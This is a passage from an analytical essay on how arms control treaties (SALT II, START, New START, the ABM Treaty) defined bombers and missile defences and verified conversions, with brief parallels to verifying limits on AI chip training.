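FRODs would not have worked well here. An unconverted B-52 could become a carrier through the same modification as the converted ones, so it would have been hard to find a visible feature showing that it could not serve as one. The Soviet side also gave up fairly little, because an unconverted B-52 still counted towards the overall limit of 2,400 and the exception did not extend to future types of bomber. These points probably explain why both sides could accept the weaker test, though this is an inference from the text, not from the negotiators' statements.

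The United States marked its converted B-52Gs with "strakelets", fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter from the US government's audit office to the Secretary of Defense, confirms that their purpose was to distinguish these aircraft from unconverted B-52s. The strakelets also housed larger air inlets that helped cool the aircraft's systems, including those supporting the cruise missiles. At that point the Air Force planned to convert 105 B-52Gs and keep 67 as ordinary bombers. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, 98 received the missiles.

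The Air Force also wanted to put strakelets on all 96 of its B-52Hs, at a cost of $35 million. GAO objected that the H model already looked different because of its larger engines, as the Soviet side had recognised in discussions leading to SALT II. Air Force engineers confirmed that the H did not need the strakelets for cooling. GAO suggested that a special marking might be enough, if the aircraft needed any mark at all. Analysts could have used a painted symbol to identify the carriers, but the symbol would not have depended on any feature of the aircraft itself.

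It also matters which aircraft carry the mark. A FROD goes on the aircraft that its owner wants to exempt, so an owner who leaves it off gains nothing. The strakelets, however, went on the aircraft that counted under the lower ceiling. A state that wanted to hide a missile carrier could have left them off, and its rival would have had to find some other sign of the missiles. The strakelets therefore helped in counting an honest state's carriers but gave much weaker protection against a dishonest state.

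Even so, the rule influenced what the Air Force built. Nearly three years after SALT II was signed, and with the treaty still unratified, the Air Force was planning a $35 million modification to add fairings that would comply with it. GAO questioned whether the fairings were necessary or the cheapest way to comply, but did not propose ignoring the requirement.

### The Bison tankers and the Tupolev-142

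The type rule also covered Soviet tankers that shared the airframe of the Myasishchev (Bison) bomber, because that type was on the list. The parties agreed that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the Soviet Union would give its 31 Myasishchev tankers FRODs showing that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The number of tankers was equal to about a fifth of the declared Soviet force of 156 heavy bombers.

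The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) had already warned that the Soviet Union could turn its Bison tankers back into bombers if it acquired new tankers based on the Il-76 transport. The paper put the number of converted Bisons at 45 to 50, considerably more than the 31 in the treaty. The agreement required a physical change that satellites could check. A declaration that the aircraft were tankers would not have met the concern about reconversion. But the treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period never began, and the case never became a legal test of whether both sides would accept a particular alteration as sufficient.

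The parties handled the Tupolev-142 differently. This anti-submarine aircraft was derived from the Tupolev-95 bomber, so it might well have needed FRODs under the ordinary rule. The Fifth Agreed Statement instead declares it a different type and exempts it from the Fourth Agreed Statement. The exemption covers the aircraft "in their current configuration", meaning the one for anti-submarine warfare. It allows the Soviet Union to improve them for that work, but does not specify any observable feature that would distinguish an improved anti-submarine aircraft from a bomber.

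The same statement says that the exemption sets no precedent, either for deciding which future aircraft are heavy bombers or for applying the FROD rule to them. This clause probably made the exemption tolerable. Exempting an aircraft by name settles a known case quickly, without requiring the parties to agree on a principle. But if the exemption could be cited as a precedent, either side could claim the same treatment for any later aircraft with a plausible second role. The disclaimer kept the exemption from weakening the rule, but it also meant that the exemption could not guide decisions in later hard cases.

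### The Backfire

The definition did not settle whether the Tupolev-22M, a new swing-wing bomber that NATO called the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. It could certainly attack Western Europe and ships at sea, but its classification depended mostly on whether it could attack the United States.

*The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a case study by a US Air Force colonel, follows the dispute from 1974 to the signing. The American delegation set up a working group to define terms such as "heavy bomber". By May 1975 the group's debate had become so acrimonious that the ambassador told the delegation to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

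The disagreement was partly about how far the Backfire could fly. American agencies broadly agreed that it could reach the United States on a one-way flight at high altitude without refuelling, if it then landed in a third country. But the Central Intelligence Agency estimated a much shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency did, and the Heritage Foundation reported estimates from 3,500 to 6,000 miles. Where an aircraft can reach depends on its load, its altitude and where it takes off, so the same bomber can be intercontinental under some assumptions and not others. The Backfire also had a probe for refuelling in the air, which could extend its range.

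The agencies also disagreed about whether capability or intended use should decide the matter, so better measurements would not have ended the argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count the Backfire because it had intercontinental range. Their chairman, General George Brown, described its capabilities as "similar or superior" to those of agreed heavy bombers, nearly the same words as the treaty's clause on future types. The State Department replied that a marginal ability to reach America did not mean the Soviet Union had designed the aircraft for that purpose. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that the bombers' bases suggested missions around the Soviet periphery. According to Croker, Defense Department staff eventually regarded the Backfire as either "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber".

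Both sides also had reasons not to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 land-based launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. It would already have had to give up 104 of these to meet the first limit, and one more for every Backfire counted. If the Americans insisted on counting aircraft with a marginal ability to reach the other side's territory, the Soviet Union could demand that American fighter-bombers based in Europe count as well. It had argued since 1969 that "strategic" should include any weapon that could reach the other side's homeland.

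The two governments settled the question of the Soviet Backfire bomber in a separate statement. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a note that called the Backfire a medium-range bomber. It said the Soviet Union would not enable the aircraft to strike the United States, either by increasing its radius of action or by other means such as in-flight refuelling, and would not raise the rate of production. Carter asked for confirmation that the rate was 30 a year. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer, and Brezhnev confirmed the figure only after an argument that ran into the next day. Carter stated that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could still have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985.

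A dispute over compliance began within two months. In August, the White House told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Carter had made clear in Vienna that any significant improvement in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the Soviet assurances. The Soviets had responded that a unilateral American interpretation of their statement did not bind them. The parties had therefore agreed on how many Backfires could be produced, but not on which upgrades were forbidden.

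### Functions that a satellite can see

Some of the Backfire commitments were much easier for the United States to verify than others. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators in 1977 that they were confident of detecting Backfires operating with tankers. Vance was less sure about a ban on upgrades to range and payload. The Defense Department thought the Soviet Union could quickly extend the bomber's range by adding fuel tanks outside the aircraft or in the weapons bay. Photographs might show a tank under the wing but probably not one in the weapons bay.

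Functionally related observable differences (FRODs) work when a function depends on something large, external and slow to change. If an aircraft needs a bomb bay to drop bombs, the lack of one is good evidence about its mission, and adding one back would take work that others might notice. Range depends partly on fuel and flight plans, which leave no comparable mark on the airframe. Where no suitable mark exists, the parties can agree to create one. SALT II also did this for missile launchers, requiring new or substantially altered launchers for multiple-warhead missiles to be visibly different on the outside from launchers for other missiles.

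Training does not change a chip in any way that a satellite could photograph. The slow cables that Scher and colleagues propose would be more like a FROD than a strakelet, because they would limit what the chips can do as well as indicate it. But the cables would be indoors, where satellites could not see them, and an operator could replace one much faster than an air force could rebuild a bomber.

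## START and New START: converting bombers and proving it

SALT II relied on satellites for verification, so it could distinguish aircraft only by features visible from above. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, also let each side send inspectors, so its definitions could depend on features inside a weapons bay. START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads, and it specified what an owner had to do to an aircraft before it stopped counting toward these limits.

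### What "distinguishable" means

The treaty calls aircraft that differ enough "distinguishable". In the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, items are distinguishable if they differ "on the basis of the totality of functional and external differences". National technical means (NTM) such as satellites must be able to observe these differences. If the inspecting side thinks such observations may be inconclusive, the differences must be visible during an inspection.

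Under SALT II, an exempt aircraft normally needed a functionally related observable difference (FROD), a single visible feature that affected the mission. START I lets an owner use one feature to change the function and another to make the change visible. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, available from the Federation of American Scientists, there must always be a functional difference, because only that makes one item truly different from another. If that difference is internal, the owner must add an external one. For example, a bomber might have a weapons bay altered so that it cannot hold nuclear weapons, and an unrelated fairing that shows inspectors which aircraft has the altered bay. Inspectors must be able to see the external feature, but it need not be detectable by satellite, and the owner need not park the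 aircraft where satellites can see it.

The verifying side decides whether its satellite images are good enough, so an owner can't refuse to show the differences by arguing that the images were clear. But the owner chooses the distinguishing features and demonstrates them to the other side at an exhibition. According to the commentary, the owner is implicitly obliged to choose meaningful ones. A dissatisfied party could complain to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the two governments discussed such problems. The definition has no test for "meaningful", so they would have had to negotiate an answer.

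### Range, weapons and size

SALT II defined future heavy bombers by comparison with the ones it listed. START I also listed existing types, but for new types it replaced the comparison with two criteria. These again applied to whole types, so a bomber was heavy if any aircraft of its type had a range over 8,000 km or was equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), meaning those with a range over 600 km.

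The dispute over the Soviet Backfire bomber had shown that an aircraft's range depends on its load, altitude and refuelling. START I therefore defines range as the distance an aircraft can fly without refuelling, starting with full tanks, carrying 7,500 kg of weapons and following the flight profile that burns the least fuel per kilometre. The aircraft must land with no more than 5% of its fuel capacity left. Two engineers with the same data on an aircraft should get about the same answer, but the rival state usually lacks that data and cannot determine fuel consumption from photographs.

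The treaty therefore adds a test based on size. If a bomber type has an "integrated planform area" of more than 310 square metres, it counts as heavy even if its owner has not declared it. The owner can rebut this presumption by giving the joint commission information showing, "to the satisfaction of the other Party", that the type meets neither of the two criteria. The treaty does not define planform area, but according to the commentary, both sides understood it as the area of the aircraft's outline seen from directly overhead, which an analyst can measure in a satellite image. The 310-square-metre threshold was meant to capture new bombers about the size of the Backfire.

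Size is only a rough guide to range, but it works well as a first test. The rival measures what it can see, and the owner, who has the flight data, must prove the rest. An unreasonable rival could reject good evidence, but the penalty for the owner is fairly mild because the aircraft only counts towards a limit.

The same figure appears in START I's ban on putting nuclear weapons on other large aeroplanes. The ban covered any aeroplane that was not initially constructed as a bomber and either had a range of 8,000 km or more or exceeded 310 square metres in area. The treaty also widened SALT II's definition of "bomber" to include types that were "later converted" to carry bombs or missiles.

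The treaty allowed the parties to agree that a particular type was not a heavy bomber even if it met the criteria. It also exempted aircraft that their owner had tested, equipped and configured exclusively for maritime operations. This allowed the United States to replace its P-3 Orion patrol aircraft without the new model counting as a heavy bomber. The maritime exemption did not apply to aircraft with long-range nuclear ALCMs, or to any essentially identical in design to a heavy bomber, even if the owner had built them from scratch for use at sea. The drafters thus accepted purpose as a test only for aircraft that did not closely resemble a bomber.

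Another exception comes from a cut-off date. A cruise missile counts as air-launched only if its owner flight-tested a missile of that type from an aircraft, or deployed one on a bomber, after 31 December 1986. The rule is written in general terms, but American negotiators chose the date to exclude the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that the United States had already tested from an aircraft.

### Former heavy bombers

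START I had a separate category, "former heavy bomber", for aircraft like the Soviet Bison tankers. It covered reconnaissance, tanker and jamming aircraft that had a heavy bomber's airframe but no equipment for nuclear weapons or conventional air-to-surface weapons. They had to meet the treaty's conversion requirements whether they were built that way or converted later. They did not count as deployed heavy bombers, but the treaty still listed their bases and regulated how their owner could scrap them. When the treaty was signed, only the Soviet Union had any.

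Even with this category, the parties exempted some aircraft by name. All Bisons became former heavy bombers except three that the Soviet Union had converted to carry oversized cargo for its space shuttle. The parties also exempted all Bear Fs and Bear Js, and 37 reconnaissance aircraft of a model that NATO called the Bear D, though any more Bear Ds that the Soviet Union produced would count as former heavy bombers. The Bear F is the Tupolev-142, the anti-submarine aircraft that SALT II had exempted twelve years earlier with a statement that this set no precedent.

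### The conversion procedure

START I sets out its conversion procedures in a protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* reproduces. The owner does the work at a declared facility, and the amount of work depends on the status it wants for the aircraft:

| New status | Weapons the aircraft must no longer be able to carry |
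|---|---|
| Heavy bomber with other nuclear weapons only | Long-range nuclear ALCMs |
| Heavy bomber with non-nuclear weapons only | All nuclear weapons |
| Training bomber or former heavy bomber | All air-to-surface weapons |

In each case the owner must modify the weapons bays to "render them incapable" of carrying the weapons in question. It must also remove or modify the external attachment joints for these weapons and for the pylons that hold them under the wing.

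The owner then moves the aircraft directly to a viewing site at the same facility, without flying it, and notifies the other side. The other side has 20 days from the day the aircraft arrives to inspect it. If inspectors come, their team leader and an escort from the host country confirm in a factual report that the inspection is complete. The aircraft gets its new status when the inspection ends or, if nobody has come, when the 20 days have passed.

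The delay keeps a converted aircraft in place long enough for inspectors to look inside. But the conversion doesn't need their approval, so a rival can't keep an aircraft in the count by withholding it. The protocol also doesn't specify what happens to the aircraft's status if the inspectors think the work is inadequate.

A bomber successfully converted to non-nuclear weapons no longer counted toward the 1,600 total. Only "non-modern" types were eligible, meaning those that had first arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier. This stopped either side from building a new bomber and immediately declaring it conventional. Neither side had any non-nuclear heavy bombers when it signed.

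The protocol's rules for eliminating a bomber are much harsher. The owner has to cut off the tail at a point that is "obviously not an assembly joint", separate the wings and cut the remaining fuselage in two. The pieces then stay in view of satellites for 90 days. The wording about joints is presumably meant to stop anyone from bolting the parts back together. The paragraphs on conversion require a bay to be incapable of carrying a weapon but set no standard for how difficult it must be to restore.

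### START II and the option of changing back

START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have made conversion easier. It would have allowed each side to "reorient" up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without the physical changes that START I required, as long as the bombers had never counted as carriers of long-range nuclear ALCMs. Each side would have had to base these aircraft apart from its nuclear bombers and use them only for non-nuclear missions. The aircraft would also have had to differ from nuclear bombers of the same type in ways that both satellites and inspectors could see.

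These differences did not have to prevent an aircraft from carrying nuclear weapons. START II relied on basing, training and markings, and it allowed a country to return an aircraft to its nuclear role after 90 days' notice. The country could not then convert the same aircraft to a conventional role again. The treaty never entered into force, so nobody found out whether these rules would have satisfied inspectors.

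### New START: one aircraft at a time

New START, signed in April 2010 and in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missile launchers and nuclear bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each side could convert individual aircraft, and only the unconverted aircraft of that type counted as nuclear bombers. The United States took different approaches to converting its two older bomber types.

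The United States converted its entire B-1 fleet. Workers welded a metal sleeve into the rear attachment point for each cruise missile pylon, which made it impossible to mount the pylon. They also removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay, so the signal that arms a nuclear weapon could not reach it. Written testimony to Congress in April 2026 still described the B-1 as non-nuclear (Gebara, 2026, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*).

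The Air Force converted only part of the B-52H fleet. Work began in September 2015 at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with aircraft 61-1021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the plan covered 30 active aircraft and 12 in desert storage, which the Air Force would otherwise have had to destroy under the treaty. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, count 41 conversions, completed by March 2017. Thirty of these aircraft are in the active fleet, ten are in storage, and one was lost in an accident. The active fleet has 76 B-52Hs, so 46 could still carry nuclear weapons.

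TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes the best public description of the work, a 2018 Russian letter of complaint that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. The Air Force removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons by code and its interconnection box, then mounted a plate to prevent the switch from being refitted. It also removed the relevant cable connectors and capped the ends of the wire bundles. These functional changes were small and entirely inside the aircraft.

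The Air Force had promised that converted aircraft would also be identifiable from the outside, to help Russia monitor compliance. TWZ reports that nuclear-capable B-52Hs now have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage. The mark is therefore on the aircraft that count toward treaty limits, as the strakelets were in the 1980s. An inspector can easily see that a bomber lacks these antennas, but that is weak evidence about its wiring.

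### The dispute over "incapable"

On 5 February 2018, the day New START's numerical limits took effect, Russia notified the United States that it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use. Russia's complaint concerned the 41 B-52Hs and 56 launch tubes for Trident missiles, four on each of 14 American submarines. START I's protocol had required a state that gave up submarine launchers to cut out the tubes or the whole missile section. The United States had instead left the tubes in place and altered them so that they could not launch a missile.

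The numbers were large enough to matter. The United States declared exactly 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers that day. If the disputed items still counted, the total would have been

$$800 + 41 + 56 = 897,$$

or 97 above the limit.

Russian officials accepted that inspectors could check whether the Americans had carried out the steps in the procedure, but objected that inspectors could not see whether those steps had permanently removed the aircraft's nuclear capability. Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint about the bombers referred to electronic equipment in the weapons bay, because the inspection rules gave Russia no way to test whether it worked. Inspectors could see that a wire had been capped, but not whether it was permanently disabled or only disconnected.

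The United States replied that it had followed the agreed conversion procedures and that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a conversion can follow every agreed step and still be easy to undo. They disagreed about the meaning of "incapable". The United States took it to mean that an aircraft could not deliver a nuclear weapon in its present state, while Russia wanted assurance that the aircraft would remain incapable.

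Later American statements support Russia's factual point. Air Force Times' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024) reports that Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, told reporters that restoring the aircraft was "relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, said that the wiring was probably still in place and that the Air Force could reinstall what it had removed. He described the partial conversion as a hedge against future uncertainty.

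The American legal argument seems stronger than the Russian one, though. The START treaties distinguish conversion from elimination, and there would be little reason to do so if conversion also had to be permanent. START I specified where to cut when the aim was to prevent reassembly. In START II, both governments had once been willing to accept conventional bombers that could return to nuclear service.

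Still, the American reading needs a lower limit on how hard a conversion is to reverse, or an owner could satisfy the treaty by removing a fuse. Negotiators could have set one by agreeing on a minimum restoration time, or on which parts the owner must destroy rather than store. A rule requiring operators to alter AI chips so they could only run inference would need a similar limit.

In 2021 the two sides extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed, without resolving the complaint. Inspections had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Scappatura and Tanter note that the suspension followed almost five years of Russian dissatisfaction with the conversions, but they give more weight to the war in Ukraine.

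### Restoring the B-52Hs

American interest in reversing the conversions grew before the treaty expired. In 2023 a congressional commission on strategic posture called for plans to return some B-52Hs to a nuclear role, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* recounts. A Senate committee then recommended that Congress order the Air Force to start the work. Joe Biden signed the final law on 23 December 2024. Its section 1626 permits reconversion but does not require it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY25 NDAA Final Summary* (2024).

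If the Secretary of the Air Force uses this authority, the work must begin within 30 days of New START's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. Scappatura and Tanter note that the law does not specify whether it covers the ten aircraft in storage. The bill's funding table seems to include them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*, it added $4.5 million for 40 aircraft, which is the 41 that were converted minus the one lost.

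The Air Force had estimated the same figure, $4.5 million, for about 30 aircraft, or around $150,000 each. By comparison, the B-52H's new engines will cost $19 billion for 76 aircraft, or $250 million each. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that restoring the bombers would cost a lot. The estimate might well leave out items such as crew training and security, but even a cost ten times higher would hardly deter a government that wanted the bombers back.

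The effect on the arsenal would be harder to predict. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so restoring 30 active aircraft would raise the fleet's maximum load from

$$46 \times 20 = 920 \quad \text{to} \quad 76 \times 20 = 1{,}520.$$

The second figure is almost as high as New START's limit of 1,550 for all deployed warheads, although the treaty would have counted those 76 bombers as only 76 warheads. Scappatura and Tanter also report an estimate of about 500 such missiles for the whole B-52 force, far too few to fill all 76 bombers. Until the United States builds more missiles, restoring the bombers would mainly let it spread the same ones over more aircraft.

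New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined, and the two countries have not negotiated a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the two presidents met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

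It is unclear whether the Air Force has started to restore any B-52Hs. Soon after the treaty expired, its Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could convert the entire fleet "if directed by the President", but would not comment on the posture of its forces. In June, *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (Liang, 2026) gave an outside estimate of about 42 nuclear-certified aircraft, which suggests no large change by then. In September, *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, cited an unnamed American military magazine as saying that the command would restore the B-52's full nuclear capability, but this account is second-hand and does not say how many aircraft have been restored. Without New START's inspections and data exchanges, Russia has to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to detect any conversions.

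## The ABM Treaty and SALT II: definitions by purpose and by test record

The bomber rules in SALT II and START classified aircraft mainly by their design, equipment and visible features. Other rules from the 1970s relied more on a weapon's purpose and how its owner had tested it. They appear in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and in the parts of SALT II that cover missiles with several warheads. An agreement on AI training would have to define an activity, and these rules came closer to doing that than the bomber rules did, because testing is an activity.

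The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The rationale was that if either side built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Each side could at first defend two areas, and after a 1974 protocol only one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. The treaty did not limit defences against aircraft, although these also consist of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators therefore had to prevent either side from upgrading its anti-aircraft missiles to destroy nuclear warheads.

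### Purpose, parts and tests

Article II of the ABM Treaty, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defines an ABM system as one meant "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or their parts in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

This definition depends on purpose, which a rival cannot observe directly, so the article offers two ways to identify the parts. An interceptor or radar counts if its owner constructed and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it is "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Under the second criterion, the owner's stated purpose is irrelevant. This criterion is also a type rule, which counts every item of a type as having a capability once any one of them has shown it. A test of one radar could bring every radar of the same design under the definition, including some that had never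 tracked a missile.

Article VI forbids the parties to give missiles, launchers or radars built for other purposes the ability to counter strategic missiles, or to test such equipment in an ABM mode. Article V forbids them to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. The parties could still develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges.

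For large radars, the parties combined a measured quantity with exemptions for particular purposes. FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) gives the formula for a radar's "potential":

$$\text{potential} = \text{mean emitted power in watts} \times \text{antenna area in square metres}.$$

The limit for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, was three million watt-square metres, calculated by multiplying average emitted power by antenna area. A radar that emitted an average of 30 kilowatts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. Radars above the limit were legal at the permitted ABM sites, for tracking objects in space, for national technical means of verification, or for early warning if they stood on the edge of the country and faced outward.

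The Soviet Union relied on the exemption for space tracking when it built a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The United States called the radar a violation. Both governments knew its location and rough size, but they argued for years about its purpose, until the Soviet Union pledged to dismantle it.

### Whether the definition covered lasers

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, which might use lasers and particle beams in space. A laser could substitute for an interceptor missile without being an interceptor, a launcher or a radar. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts, and barred only their deployment. Until then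 the administration had told Congress and its allies that Article V applied to such systems.

Supporters of this "broad" interpretation argued that "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the kinds of parts that existed in 1972. Their best evidence was Agreed Statement D, which the two delegations initialled on the day of signing. It provides that if anyone creates ABM systems "based on other physical principles", the parties will discuss specific limits on them and amend the treaty to include them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, reasoned that this statement would be unnecessary if Article II already covered such systems. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* added that the drafters must have permitted the development of advanced systems, since they had evidently anticipated it.

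Defenders of the older, "narrow" interpretation argued that "currently" showed the list only gave examples from 1972. Article V has no exception for new technology, and Agreed Statement D itself calls the future devices "ABM systems". They said the statement was needed because the American military wanted to keep the option of developing and testing lasers at fixed sites on land. The treaty allowed this, and the statement made clear that neither side could deploy the lasers there without a further agreement. John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the American negotiators, pointed out that the broad interpretation would also have been a strange bargain for Moscow. The Soviet Union was good at producing existing systems in large numbers, while the United States was better at inventing new ones. The Soviet side would have accepted a permanent ban on what it did well and left the United States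 free to develop and test exotic weapons.

In *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, law professor Leon Irish (1986) shows that the drafters could easily have avoided the dispute by writing "any current system" to exclude lasers, or "whether based on current or new physical principles or technologies" to include them. Irish thought that the treaty alone favoured the narrow interpretation, since a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly ignore new weapons. But he thought Agreed Statement D outweighed this and favoured the broad interpretation. He also argued that if the two sides had understood the text differently, each was bound only by what both had agreed to, which was a ban on deployment.

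Irish did not have access to the classified negotiating record, and the excerpts the government later released weaken this conclusion. Rhinelander had said that the Americans added "currently consisting of" to keep the definition open. Irish found this hard to accept, because the definition would have been clearer without the phrase. According to the record, a Soviet negotiator wanted in December 1971 to connect the definition to the list with "namely" or "consisting of", which would have closed it. The American Raymond Garthoff reminded the Soviet side that there could be future systems and proposed "currently consisting of" instead. The Soviet delegation agreed the next day and described this as a significant concession. That autumn, its negotiator on Article V had also confirmed that the ban covered "any type of present or future components".

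The narrow interpretation therefore seems the better one, though it depends heavily on one adverb. SALT II handled a similar problem more explicitly seven years later. Under its agreed statements, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a warhead is independently targetable if certain known devices or "other devices which may be developed in the future" steer it to its own target. A definition of training that named today's methods would need a clause like this to cover new ones.

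### How the dispute ended

The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Paul Nitze called the legal question ambiguous in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. Nitze had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control. He warned that the new reading of the treaty could also help the Soviet Union. The American case against the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on the intent of the treaty as a whole, while the Soviet defence relied on the literal words of one agreed statement. If Washington read Agreed Statement D in isolation, it would find it harder to object when Moscow did the same with the statement on radars.

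After NATO allies protested, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* recounts that the United States considered the broad interpretation fully justified but would keep to the narrow one, which allowed all the tests it had planned. This did not satisfy the Soviet Union, which until September 1989 refused to sign an agreement on offensive weapons unless the two sides settled how to interpret the ABM Treaty. The argument over a definition therefore became a serious obstacle to START.

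The two governments never resolved the question between themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer completed a further study in 1987 that again supported the broad interpretation, while Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, reached the opposite conclusion based on what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972. Late that year Congress barred SDI tests that went beyond the narrow interpretation, and it renewed the restriction annually. George H. W. Bush nevertheless kept the broad interpretation as official policy. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States returned to the narrow interpretation on 13 July 1993, under Bill Clinton, almost eight years after McFarlane's broadcast.

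During those years the treaty continued to restrain American testing, mainly because Congress controlled the funding. A rival state could not have counted on Congress to do this. With a legislature that was weaker or more sympathetic to the programme, a government could have acted on its own interpretation, and the other side's only real remedies would have been to protest or withdraw.

### What counted as a test

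The phrase "tested in an ABM mode" was also unclear, and in 1972 the parties had no agreed definition of it. Under a definition the American delegation offered that April, an interceptor would count if its owner tested it against a target that flew like a strategic missile, alongside an ABM test at the same test site, or at an altitude too high for shooting down aircraft. Because the statement was unilateral, it showed how Washington would judge Soviet tests but did not commit Moscow to the same standard.

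Radars were especially hard to judge. Many are built for other purposes, such as watching for aircraft or satellites, but also detect missiles that fly within range. Both countries also operated air-defence radars at the ranges where they tested ABM equipment. A radar switched on during an ABM test might be used for range safety, or it might be gathering the data its designers needed to make it track warheads.

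The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978) replaced the bare phrase with a list of events, all of which had to occur after the treaty's signature:

| Component | Events that made it "tested in an ABM mode" |
|---|---|
| Interceptor | An ABM radar guided it in an attempt to intercept a strategic missile, or guided it after launch from an ABM launcher |
| Launcher | It launched an ABM interceptor |
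| Radar | It guided an ABM interceptor, or tracked a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that was guiding one or tracking the missile for that purpose |

An attempted interception counted even if it failed, so neither side could escape the rule by missing on purpose. A test target counted as a strategic missile if it flew like one over the relevant part of its path. The statement exempted early-warning radars, radars for tracking objects in space or for national technical means of verification (NTM), and radars built and used only as instruments for weapons tests. For other radars, Buchheim (1978), speaking for the United States in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, distinguished between a radar tracking a missile and a missile passing through the radar's field of view.

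The parties gave up some ambiguous activities. They agreed not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same range at the same time, and not to use air-defence radars there to take measurements of strategic missiles, so neither side had to work out why a particular radar was on. This did not fully settle the issue, since FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists a further June 1985 understanding on air-defence radars at test ranges.

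The list has its own weakness because its definitions partly depend on one another. An interceptor can qualify through its connection with an ABM launcher and radar, and a launcher qualifies by firing an ABM interceptor. This works well when a state adds a new part to a familiar system, but less well when all the parts are new. The drafters anticipated one such case and agreed to hold further discussions if interceptors were developed that could find their targets without an ABM radar. Six years later the United States demonstrated an interceptor guided by an infrared sensor.

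Outsiders also could not easily check how the parties applied the list. The list's specific provisions were still classified in 2000, more than twenty years after the two commissioners initialled it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

### Speed and range limits in 1997

The treaty also left "strategic ballistic missile" undefined. In 1972 the parties treated a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 km as strategic. By the 1990s some missiles built for regional wars flew much further, including a Chinese one with a range of 3,500 km. If 1,400 km was the dividing line, the ABM Treaty would restrict defences against these weapons too. After Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better "theatre" defences against regional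 missiles. In 1993 it began talks on where to draw the line.

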